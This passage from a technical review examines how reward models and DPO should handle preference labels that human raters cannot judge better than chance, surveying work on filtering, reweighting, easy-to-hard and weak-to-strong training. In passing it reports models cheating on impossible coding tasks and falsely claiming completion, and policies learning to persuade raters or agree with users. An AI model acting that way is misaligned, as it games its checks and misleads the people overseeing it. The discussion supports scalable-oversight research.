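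*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides direct evidence that assistance hides a model's errors. In the study, 410 people labelled texts on subjective tasks, and some of them saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against those labels, it scored much higher than it did against labels from unassisted people.

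The danger is greatest when the assistant and the policy come from the same model, because the assistant is likely to miss the mistakes the policy makes. Using a different company's model may not be enough. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and those of unassisted people. People's judgments are useful partly because their mistakes differ from a model's, and showing them the assistant's conclusions removes some of that difference.

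Annotation projects can record a rater's own judgement before showing any help. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making an initial choice. This preserves an independent label on items where the rater has some ability. It is less useful when raters perform at chance, because their first answers are no more accurate than random guesses. It also doesn't stop raters from deferring afterwards. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiments stated an initial view, and many still moved towards wrong answers.

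Before training on assisted labels, developers could test whether the assistant passes its mistakes on to raters. They could insert known bugs into sound programs, pair each flawed version with its original, and keep the pairs in which the assistant prefers the flawed version. If raters with the assistant choose the sound program less often than raters without it, the assistant is misleading raters. The result may not carry over perfectly to real comparisons, because a planted bug can differ from one that a model writes and does not detect.

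## Dropping, down-weighting or relabelling hard comparisons

Suppose raters can't tell which calendar program loses a booking, even with an assistant's help. The developer already has their labels and must decide what to do with them. The simplest choice is to delete the comparisons. The developer could also give them less weight, change what the labels record, correct for the raters' error rate, or pay for better labels. Some of these options move the scores in opposite directions.

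### What each option does to the scores

Deleting pairs on which raters split evenly leaves the reward model with the margin it learned from other comparisons, such as the 2 points in the earlier example. This is the right outcome if that margin is correct, but the model loses any information that only the deleted pairs contained.

To down-weight a comparison, the developer multiplies its loss by a number w between 0 and 1:

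loss = −w log σ(m)

Here m is the margin in favour of the response the rater preferred. Lowering a pair's weight shrinks its gradient but doesn't change the margin at which the average gradient is zero. If the reward model can fit the hard pairs separately from the rest, enough training will still take their margin to zero. A lower weight helps when easy and hard pairs share features, because the easy pairs then have more influence on the fit. In the earlier two-feature example, where half the pairs were hard, halving the hard pairs' weight would raise the score for correctness from 0.90 to 1.23 and lower the score for persuasiveness from 0.49 to 0.38.

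With several votes on a pair, the developer can use the share q that preferred response A as a soft label:

loss = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

where m is now A's margin over B. This is equivalent to training on every vote, so an even split pulls the margin to zero. With only one vote per pair, developers can still set q a little below 1, which they call label smoothing. A value of 0.9 stops the margin from growing past 2.20.

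*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) justifies graded labels by assuming that each rater's answer is an unbiased draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under that assumption, the labels are good estimates of what people prefer, so if a confident explanation misleads most people, the labels will reproduce their mistake.

The effect of recording a tie depends on the loss. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a platform on which people compare videos. If r is 1 or −1 for a preference and 0 for a tie, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(r × m). At r = 0 this equals 0.69 whatever the margin, so declaring a tie has the same effect as not answering. A soft label of 0.5 also represents a tie, but it pulls the two scores together. So does a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, which makes a tie a separate outcome:

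P(A preferred) = σ(m − τ), P(B preferred) = σ(−m − τ), P(tie) = the remainder

The number τ sets how close two responses must be before raters tend to call a tie. A tie is most likely when the two scores are equal, so training on recorded ties moves the scores closer together.

Pulling the scores together makes sense if raters chose "tie" because the programs were equally good. But a rater who can't find the flaw may also choose "tie" to mean "I can't tell", in which case it would be better to leave the scores alone. Separate buttons would let the developer treat the two answers differently. Huang and colleagues delete every comparison that their procedure estimates to be a tie, which avoids pulling scores together by mistake but also discards real ties.

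### Correcting for an estimated flip rate

A developer may instead assume that each label had some probability ε of coming out reversed. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare three ways to build this into DPO. One, called cDPO, uses 1 − ε as a soft label. Another, rDPO, is Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, which matches the loss on clean labels on average. Xu and colleagues' own method, FA-DPO, lets ε differ between comparisons and uses

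loss = −log [ (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) ]

where p = σ(m) is the model's probability that the recorded label is the true preference. Each method pushes the margin towards the recorded label with a different strength:

| Method | Strength of the push | ε = 0.3, margin 0 | ε = 0.45, margin 0 | ε = 0.5, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | 1 − p − ε | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.38 |
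| rDPO | 1 − p + ε / (1 − 2ε) | 1.25 | 5.00 | undefined |
| FA-DPO | (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε] | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

The last column describes a coin-flip label on a pair where the model already favours the recorded response by 2 points. cDPO pulls the margin back towards zero, as any soft label of 0.5 would. FA-DPO ignores the label, which amounts to deleting the comparison. rDPO makes larger updates as labels get noisier, because it must amplify a fainter signal. At ε = 0.45, a single wrong label produces an update ten times as large as it would in ordinary DPO.

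FA-DPO would therefore handle random labels correctly if the developer knew which labels were random. Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the two responses' lengths, scores and probabilities under the policy, alternating between training the policy and updating the estimate. But the formula predicts an even split whether p or ε is 0.5, so it can't distinguish two equally good programs from two that differ in a way raters can't see.

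Xu and colleagues simulated labelling errors in UltraFeedback. They first removed pairs whose ratings differed by 0.5 or less, then reversed some of the remaining labels, selected by a randomly chosen function of features such as length. With 40% reversed, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for rDPO. FA-DPO did worse with only 10% reversed (67.2%). It could do well at 40% because the reversals followed a pattern, and a reversed label is as informative as a correct one once the method has identified it as reversed. Coin-flip labels have no such pattern, and the initial filter had already removed the pairs most likely to be hard.

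### Modelling what each rater knows

Another approach is to estimate how much each rater knows about each item:

P(A preferred) = σ(a × m)

This is Sun and colleagues' formula with a separate ability a for every rater and item. If a is zero, the label has no effect on the scores. If a is small but positive, a slim majority can indicate a large difference in quality. When 55% of raters prefer the sound program, ordinary training would give a margin of 0.2. If those raters' ability is 0.1, the best margin is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, which is the true gap in the earlier example.

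The correction magnifies errors too. With 100 labels, the standard error of that margin is also about 2, so the data would hardly rule out the possibility that the two programs are equally good. If the developer mistakenly thinks the raters' ability is 0.2, the estimated margin halves.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match their true values. Where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave factuality more weight than existing methods did. This is encouraging because raters can miss factual errors.

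The right value of a is hard to find. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates each crowdworker's competence together with the scores of the items, but overall competence is a poor guide to whether a rater can find a timing bug. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding emotions, estimates separate reliabilities for different kinds of judgement, but warns that these are model estimates, not measured accuracy. Estimates based on agreement also reward raters for sharing an error, as Huang and colleagues' procedure does. Test items with known answers would be a sounder basis. If a rater misses every planted timing bug, the value of a should be close to zero when they judge real ones.

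A single number for a rater's ability can't represent an error that raters share. The model of the raters has to include whatever misleads them, such as confidence, and the developer then has to leave that out of the reward. The developer can't tell from labels alone which of the raters' preferences are mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* extends Lang and colleagues' work by interpreting feedback in light of what the rater believes the AI did. It relaxes the requirement to know those beliefs precisely and tentatively suggests using the internal representations of adapted foundation models, but it finds that some ambiguity can remain.

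### Deleting what a model finds hard

Most experiments on deleting hard comparisons measure how hard they are for a model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a preference dataset randomly into halves and train a model on each half with DPO. They then compute the loss on each comparison using the model that was not trained on it. They do this for three random splits (six models in total) and average each comparison's three losses. A high loss means that the rest of the data did not help the models predict the label. Their method, Selective DPO, deletes the comparisons with the highest losses and trains on the rest, from easy to hard.

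Gao and colleagues trained models on the easier half of UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had a win rate of 28.9%, up from 12.5% with ordinary DPO, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion had 25.3%, up from 15.5%. The "9–16%" gain they report is in percentage points. Shuffling the easy comparisons worked about as well, so the order of training hardly mattered.

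Part of the gain may come from length. Gao and colleagues say that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses, and after correcting for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, repeated the comparison on a Llama 3 model of the same size with a different judge. The raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-corrected win rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Deleting hard comparisons clearly doesn't help every model, since Selective DPO did far worse than DPO (1.1% against 20.3%) when they started from a version of Llama 3 that already followed instructions well.

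Gao and colleagues argue that the deleted comparisons were too hard for the models rather than mislabelled. To check, they reversed the labels on the 40% of comparisons with the highest losses and trained again. Performance declined as before.

Reversing the labels didn't improve training, so it's unlikely that most of them were wrong. If 80% had been wrong, reversal would have left only 20% wrong, and training should have improved. But the test can't rule out labels at chance, because half of them would be wrong both before and after reversal. It would be more informative to check whether reversal made training worse, as it should have if most of the labels were right.

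Their second argument is that the best share of the data to train on grows with the size of the model. On a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons, a 3-billion-parameter model performed best when trained on the easiest 64%, a 7-billion-parameter model on the easiest 71%, and a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest 81%. This supports their explanation, because a bigger model can learn harder distinctions but can't learn anything about quality from random labels. However, a bigger model may also be better at ranking the data by difficulty. If 19% of the labels were useless and the ranking put them all last, the best share would be 81%. A worse ranking would mix some of them in earlier, so performance would peak at a smaller share.

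The examples in Gao and colleagues' paper suggest that both explanations are partly right. The labels shown near the 60% mark are correct, but the tasks require skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues consider two of the three comparisons with the highest losses mislabelled.

Filtering by loss is also a poor way to remove random labels, because the labels it keeps reinforce what the models that compute the losses already preferred. Suppose raters guess on 100 pairs of programs, and the models favour the more confident program by 2 points in each pair. About 50 labels will agree with the models by chance and have a loss of 0.13, while the other 50 will have a loss of 2.13. Deleting the high-loss labels leaves about 50 that all favour confidence, so the random guesses now look like a shared error. If the models had favoured the sound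 program, the same filter would have left about 50 correct labels.

Deleting hard comparisons also lowers performance on hard tasks. The Mistral model scored 14.5% on school mathematics problems when trained with Selective DPO, compared with 30.4% when trained with DPO.

### Fine-tuning on the chosen response

Pang and colleagues agree that DPO can go wrong on hard pairs but think deleting them is wasteful. DPO trains a policy to widen the gap in likelihood between the two responses, which it can do while making both less likely. They suggest that this happens most when the responses are similar. Hard pairs could therefore do harm even if every label were correct.

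Their method, MixDPO, measures difficulty by the gap between the ratings that a language model gave the two responses. It first trains with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, from easy to hard. On the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with gaps below 0.5, it then fine-tunes the policy to imitate the chosen response:

loss = −(1 / T) × Σ log π(token t of y_w | x, earlier tokens of y_w)

where T is the number of tokens in the chosen response y_w. The rejected response plays no part.

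With Llama 3, MixDPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 9.4% to 14.4%, and the raw rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as the judge, it did worse than DPO (16.6% against 20.4%). Pang and colleagues also tested the model without the final stage, fine-tuning on the hard pairs, and found that this stage improved the length-corrected rate but not the raw one. When they raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 1.5, which sent about half the data to fine-tuning, the raw rate dropped to 2.6%, lower than before any preference training.

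The gain from hard pairs may not depend on the label, which only decides which of two responses with nearly equal ratings the policy imitates. Training on the rejected responses instead would test this. If that worked just as well, the policy would have needed only good examples, not the preference between them. If the gain disappeared, the labels on hard pairs would contain useful information that DPO failed to extract. A third run that imitated one response from each pair, picked at random, would show what to expect from coin-flip labels.

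Pang and colleagues trained models with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings, so the ratings gave no reason to prefer the chosen one. Llama 3's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both responses were good and to 7.6% when both were poor. Mistral's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9% respectively. Training on pairs with tied ratings therefore had no consistent effect across the two models.

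Good examples alone were not enough either: fine-tuning Llama 3 on all the chosen responses, without DPO, gave a raw win rate of only 1.7%. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) are more favourable to fine-tuning in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They simulated unreliable supervision with small models and people short of time, and concluded that refining the fine-tuning examples was more useful than optimising preferences.

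Whether imitating the chosen calendar programs helps would depend on how good the policy already was. If raters guess between one sound and one flawed program, they choose the sound one half the time. Imitating their choices could help a policy that writes sound programs 10% of the time, but would probably harm one that does so 90% of the time.

### Human labels that reward models can't predict

UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, so results on it may not apply to human raters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, studied Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which people labelled. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. For each comparison, they averaged the ten models' margins in favour of the recorded label and called the result the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter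 of the training data, which means that on average the models gave the rejected response a higher score, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

To check the measure, they had GPT-4 label a separate set of comparisons. Its labels matched 95.6% of the human labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group with strength near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. They also split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out comparisons. Those trained on the next two tenths were right about half the time, and the rest did much better.

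Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth made those comparisons useful. Reversal should not help in the next fifth, where the labels were effectively random. Gao and colleagues reversed the hardest 40% of their data at once, so a similar mixture of labels could have hidden any benefit from reversal, although their dataset was different.

Wang and colleagues tried several treatments. They reversed or smoothed the labels with negative strength, and they added a term to the loss:

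loss = −log σ(m − μ)

When the preference strength μ is 3, a comparison's loss is small only if the margin is well above 3, while a μ near zero gives almost the ordinary loss. Reversing or smoothing the suspect labels made the later reinforcement learning more stable. In evaluations by GPT-4, policies trained with the new methods responded much better to harmful prompts but improved less on requests for help.

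A comparison can have low preference strength even when its raters weren't guessing. An expert may notice an error, such as a lost booking, and give a correct label that no reward model can predict. Mistakes that raters share are easy to predict, so those comparisons will have high preference strength. Agreement with GPT-4 doesn't establish that a label is correct either, since GPT-4 may make the same mistakes as the raters.

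None of these studies selected hard comparisons by human accuracy. Gao and colleagues used a model's loss, Pang and colleagues used a model's ratings, and Wang and colleagues used the margins of reward models. To study comparisons where raters perform at chance, researchers would need gold labels to find the kinds of comparison that raters get right about half the time. They could then train one reward model with those comparisons removed and another with the same number removed at random, and test both against gold labels.

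### Why disagreement is a poor filter

Without gold labels, a developer might keep only the comparisons on which raters agree. This removes many guesses but keeps errors that raters share. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Two who each follow the same misleading cue 95% of the time agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. A developer who keeps only batches of comparisons with at least 85% agreement would discard the accurate raters' batch and keep the misled raters'.

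The same problem arises if the developer checks each pair separately. The table assumes that the misleading cue has no connection with quality.

| Raters | Pairs kept if two agree | Pairs kept if all five agree | Accuracy on the pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, errors independent | 82% | 59% | about 99% or higher |
| Guessing | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| Following a shared cue 95% of the time | 90.5% | 77% | 50% |

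Requiring five raters to agree removes nearly all the guesses, but it also favours raters who make the same mistake, and stricter rules favour them more. If the accurate and the misled raters had each labelled half of the data, the misled raters' share of the remaining labels would rise to 57%.

A disagreement filter also removes comparisons that nobody got wrong, including the disputes over taste that Zhang and colleagues found to be common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends asking whether a rater's answer reflects a stable preference, a weak one, or none before deciding how to combine answers. The developer would also have to ask whether the preference follows from a mistake, which the votes don't show.

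### Sending comparisons for better labels

Hard comparisons may be worth more labelling effort. *RLTHF* describes a way to choose which ones people should label. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The developer then ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label. The labels with the least support are reversed without being checked, and people label the comparisons ranked just above those. The developer retrains the reward model on the human labels and the GPT-4o labels it supports most strongly, then repeats the cycle.

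On Anthropic's data, people labelled only 6% of the comparisons, and the share of human preferences that the reward model predicted correctly rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, labelling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen comparisons gave much smaller gains. The procedure therefore finds comparisons on which GPT-4o and people differ, and it treats the person as right. If people can't judge the comparison, the procedure replaces a doubtful label with a random one, then repeats the random label several times in the training data to give human labels extra weight.

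For the calendar programs, a better label would have to come from automatic tests or from an engineer given more than fifteen minutes. Such a label can justify a price many times higher, since one label at 90% accuracy is worth 64 labels at 55%.

Developers also don't need to buy better labels for every hard comparison. Suppose an engineer checks 400 randomly chosen pairs of one kind and finds that ordinary raters were right on 200 of them. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to conclude that the raters' other labels on that kind of pair are weak evidence of quality. The engineer's answers could also show whether raters guessed, which would only add noise, or followed a cue such as confidence, which would teach the reward model a mistake.

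## Whether training on easier comparisons carries over to the hardest ones

Suppose a developer deletes every comparison between long calendar programs because raters pick the better one no more often than chance. The remaining comparisons are between short programs, in which raters find most of the bugs. People will still ask the finished model for long programs, so the developer is relying on the model to apply what it learned from short ones.

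### The argument over giving up the hardest labels

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) make the optimistic case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions, and concluded that supervising models on tasks people struggle to judge "may be easier than previously thought". They attribute this to how much a large model has already learned from its original training text. A few clear examples can be enough to draw out that knowledge, which then applies to hard questions too.

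Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, add that judging an answer is easier than producing one. A reward model trained on easy problems might therefore stay useful on problems the policy can't yet solve.

This case is strongest where raters guess or share an error, since training on such labels can be worse than leaving them out.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the best case against trusting the result. They are concerned with AI systems that do safety research, where people often can't tell good work from bad. Their main objection is that "you cannot directly measure generalisation" on a task whose results you can't evaluate. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices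 the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite signs that models behave worse as tasks get harder. In company tests with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples.

But Bowkis and colleagues also reject direct training on human feedback for these tasks, because approval there doesn't indicate correctness. Both sides would stop treating the raters' choices as the truth, but they disagree about how far to trust a model trained without those choices. Deleting labels that are at chance loses no supervision, because they provided none. The danger is that the developer also stops examining how the model behaves on those comparisons.

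*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), a talk about experiments at OpenAI, took a position between the two. Leike called the extreme version, in which developers collect ordinary feedback and hope for the best, "the RLHF YOLO story" ("you only live once"), and was sceptical of it but wanted researchers to test it.

### Hard prompts without hard comparisons

Removing hard comparisons from the reward model's training data doesn't remove hard prompts, such as requests for long programs, from the policy's training. If the policy's training still includes them, the reward model has to score responses beyond the oversight frontier, the level of difficulty at which raters no longer beat chance even with the help they have. The developer could remove the hard prompts too, but then the policy would get no feedback on long programs before people start asking for them.

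The reward model may have learned to rely on something other than correctness. Suppose raters are right on 90% of easy pairs, and the correct response is also the more confident one in 80% of them. Where the reward model can detect correctness, confidence doesn't help it predict the raters' choices, and the best-fitting reward margin is 2.20 in favour of the correct response. Where it can't, confidence is the best available predictor. Raters pick the more confident response in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs, so the best-fitting margin is 1.05 in favour of that response.

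If the reward model can't find the lost booking in a long program, it will probably still rely on confidence, even if confidence has nothing to do with soundness in long programs. The margin of 1.05 is larger than the 0.85 it learned in the earlier example, where persuasiveness swayed the raters on every pair, even though confidence swayed none of the raters in this one. So the policy may still learn to persuade after the hard comparisons are deleted.

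Easy pairs offer a remedy because people know which response is right. The developer can keep adding easy pairs in which the confident response is wrong until raters pick the confident response half the time overall. Its margin then falls to zero. This works only for cues the developer has thought of.

### What easy-to-hard experiments found

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training data easy data could provide:

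supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

If a model's accuracy on hard questions is 50% without training on either easy or hard questions, 58% after training on easy ones, and 60% after training on hard ones, then easy data recovers 8 of the 10 points gained from hard data, or 80% of the gap.

The questions ranged from school science to college mathematics and physics. Hase and colleagues sorted them by school grade, number of reasoning steps and several other measures of difficulty. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, training on easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The share fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science and mathematics, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

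They also compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often. Easy data gave better results on college questions once the error rates reached about 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones. A label that is right 80% of the time still carries 36% of the information in a perfect label, so hard labels became the worse choice long before their accuracy fell to chance. However, they trained each model on only one kind of data, so the comparison doesn't show whether easy labels work better alone or together with hard ones, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to delete.

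The training sets were also tiny, with about ten examples in a prompt or 160 for fine-tuning. That is suitable for testing how well training draws out knowledge a model already has. With thousands of correctly labeled hard examples, the model trained on hard data might have had a larger lead over the one trained on easy data.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on easy problems could score solutions to hard ones. They used competition mathematics, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained the reward model only on easy problems, to judge whether each step of a solution was correct. They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with either repeated rounds of DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method.

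| Policy training | Problems practised | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions only | easy | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO, reward for the right final answer | easy | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO, with the easy-trained reward model added | easy and hard | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Repeated DPO, with the easy-trained reward model | easy | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Repeated DPO, with the easy-trained reward model | easy and hard | 49.6% | 10.7% |

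The best policies scored 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier policy trained on all levels. Nearly all of their improvement over imitation was on easy problems. Judging by the percentages, the test set appears to have 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% means 42 correct answers instead of 39. Practising on hard problems lowered hard accuracy with DPO. Hard accuracy rose slightly with PPO, but that run also added the reward model, so the cause is unclear. The margins of error are about 4 points, so none of these differences on hard problems is conclusive.

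The reward model helped more when it chose among finished programs than when it was used for reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a reward model on introductory programming problems, then had the reward model pick the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. The share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%. Picking at random would have left it at 3.3%, so the reward model had learned something from easy problems that applied to harder ones. Reinforcement learning may have gained less because it amplifies a reward model's mistakes far more than choosing among 16 programs does.

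In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got a less encouraging result with chess. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on puzzles that people find easy, with correct solutions. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as without puzzle training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, accuracy was generally higher when the training data also included harder examples with correct labels. Easy data therefore doesn't fully replace correct labels for hard examples, which developers may have no way to get.

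### Keeping weak labels and hoping the model sees past them

Burns and colleagues mainly studied the opposite policy, in which the developer keeps every label from a poor supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They then calculated

performance gap recovered = (Student − Supervisor) / (Ceiling − Supervisor)

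where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. In reward modelling for ChatGPT, large models usually recovered only about 10%.

Hase and colleagues point out that this measure counts knowledge the student had before training. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the untrained student 70%, the trained student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student recovers 60% of the gap by Burns and colleagues' measure, but only 20% by Hase and colleagues' measure, which starts from the untrained student's score.

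Leike took the reward-modelling result as "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale", but noted that people differ from small models and that raters in 2024 could usually still tell which response was better. The result also calls for caution because the experiment treated human raters' choices as the correct labels, so its ceiling measured agreement with raters. On comparisons where raters are at chance, failing to match their choices would not make a student any worse.

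Burns and colleagues also tried keeping only the 5 to 20% of examples on which the small model was most confident. This helped when the model's labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70 to 80%, which supports dropping labels near chance but not mediocre ones. The filtering also depended on the small model's confidence tracking its accuracy, and people's confidence doesn't always do so. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, for example, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

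The kind of error mattered as much as the number. When Burns and colleagues reversed labels at random, large models could learn the underlying rule and do much better than their labels. When the errors followed a pattern that was easy to copy, the large models copied them. In an extreme test, the researchers wrote the small model's label into each prompt, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing. They warn that future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes because they will have learned from so much human writing.

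One method let the student overrule its labels. It replaced each label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

with α rising to as much as 0.75 during training. For the largest gap between supervisor and student, the share recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For a pair of long programs with a coin-flip label, this would give the student's own view most of the weight. That helps if the student can recognise the sound program, but if it favours the confident one, training will reinforce that preference.

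### Labels that come from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with human labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It scores a set by

α × Σ log P(label i | item i, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. Labels contradict each other when, for example, one ranks program A above program B and another ranks B above A. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the most likely label according to the model, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

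One test is unusually close to the problem of raters at chance. The task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five people labelled 53.8% of the training pairs and 60% of the test pairs correctly. The model reached about 80% accuracy using its own labels, the same as with correct labels, and did worse with the human labels. A model can therefore have an ability that its raters lack, and their labels can fail to bring it out.

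On comparisons between chatbot responses, training on the model's own labels gave 68.0% accuracy, against 65.5% with human labels. The gold labels were majority votes of four raters, so this accuracy measures how well the model predicts popular judgement. Wen and colleagues also used model-generated labels to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another of Anthropic's reward models gave this assistant as high an average score as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where the human labels were probably better.

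The method can find only concepts that come naturally to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It would be harder to notice if the method found the wrong concept. Labels that always favoured the more confident calendar program, for example, would still be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions.

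Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this danger in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They showed a model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and added a line saying that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the added feature was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense, presumably because those features were less salient to the model. Nearly all the methods sorted statements about politics by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

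The tests included an easy-to-hard method, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations. It was trained on statements about which of two numbers was larger, a task very different from the ones it was tested on. It beat the label-free methods at spotting malicious computer commands when nearly all their training examples were harmless. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, while no label-free method exceeded 0.75. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so these results don't contradict Hase and colleagues, but they show that a method that succeeds on a standard benchmark may fail when the data contain a distracting cue.

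The methods' scores also didn't indicate when there was no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value statements, which have no correct label and should receive middling scores, but the scores for the political statements varied almost as much as those for the solutions. By the same reasoning, a large difference between a reward model's scores for two long programs isn't evidence that the model has found the flaw in either.

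Other label-free methods reward a model for being certain, or for giving an answer that matches most of its other attempts. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) cites work in which training a model to be less uncertain improved its reasoning without labels. But a model's attempts can agree on a wrong answer, just as raters can. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

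### Telling the model how reliable the feedback was

Evaluation-conditioned training lets developers keep doubtful feedback without presenting it as the truth. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training prompts and rely on the model to behave accordingly. For the calendar programs, a training prompt might describe a rater who had fifteen minutes and ran no tests, while the prompt at release would describe an engineer with unlimited time.

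Harris and colleagues tried this on single-digit addition. A user proposes an answer and the model decides whether it is right, but the simulated evaluator also rewards agreement with the user:

| User's answer | Reward if the model accepts it | Reward if the model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| wrong | s | 1 |

The number s measures how easily the evaluator is misled, and training used values from 0.5 to 1.5. If those values are evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer earns an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it. A model that isn't given s therefore gains no reward by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, much as if its evaluators were at chance on wrong answers. A model that is given s can learn that some evaluators reward the truth and others reward agreement.

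After training, Harris and colleagues told the model that s was zero, a value it had not been trained on. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. However, the method was unreliable, since three of the nine training runs produced models that kept the original model's habit of agreeing.

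The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. A language model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The score before either training was 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

The addition test worked because some of the evaluators rewarded the truth, and the descriptions let the model identify them. If raters are still guessing about long programs after an hour, just as they are after fifteen minutes, a description of their working time doesn't show which raters are more accurate. The model would have to learn from easier programs that more time makes raters more accurate, then apply that to long programs, where more time had never made a difference. Harris and colleagues' experiments didn't test this and used no human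 raters.

### Why the tests stop short of the hardest items

All the accuracy figures above depend on gold labels, so they come from tasks whose answers somebody could check. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to problems that people cannot label reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific questions.

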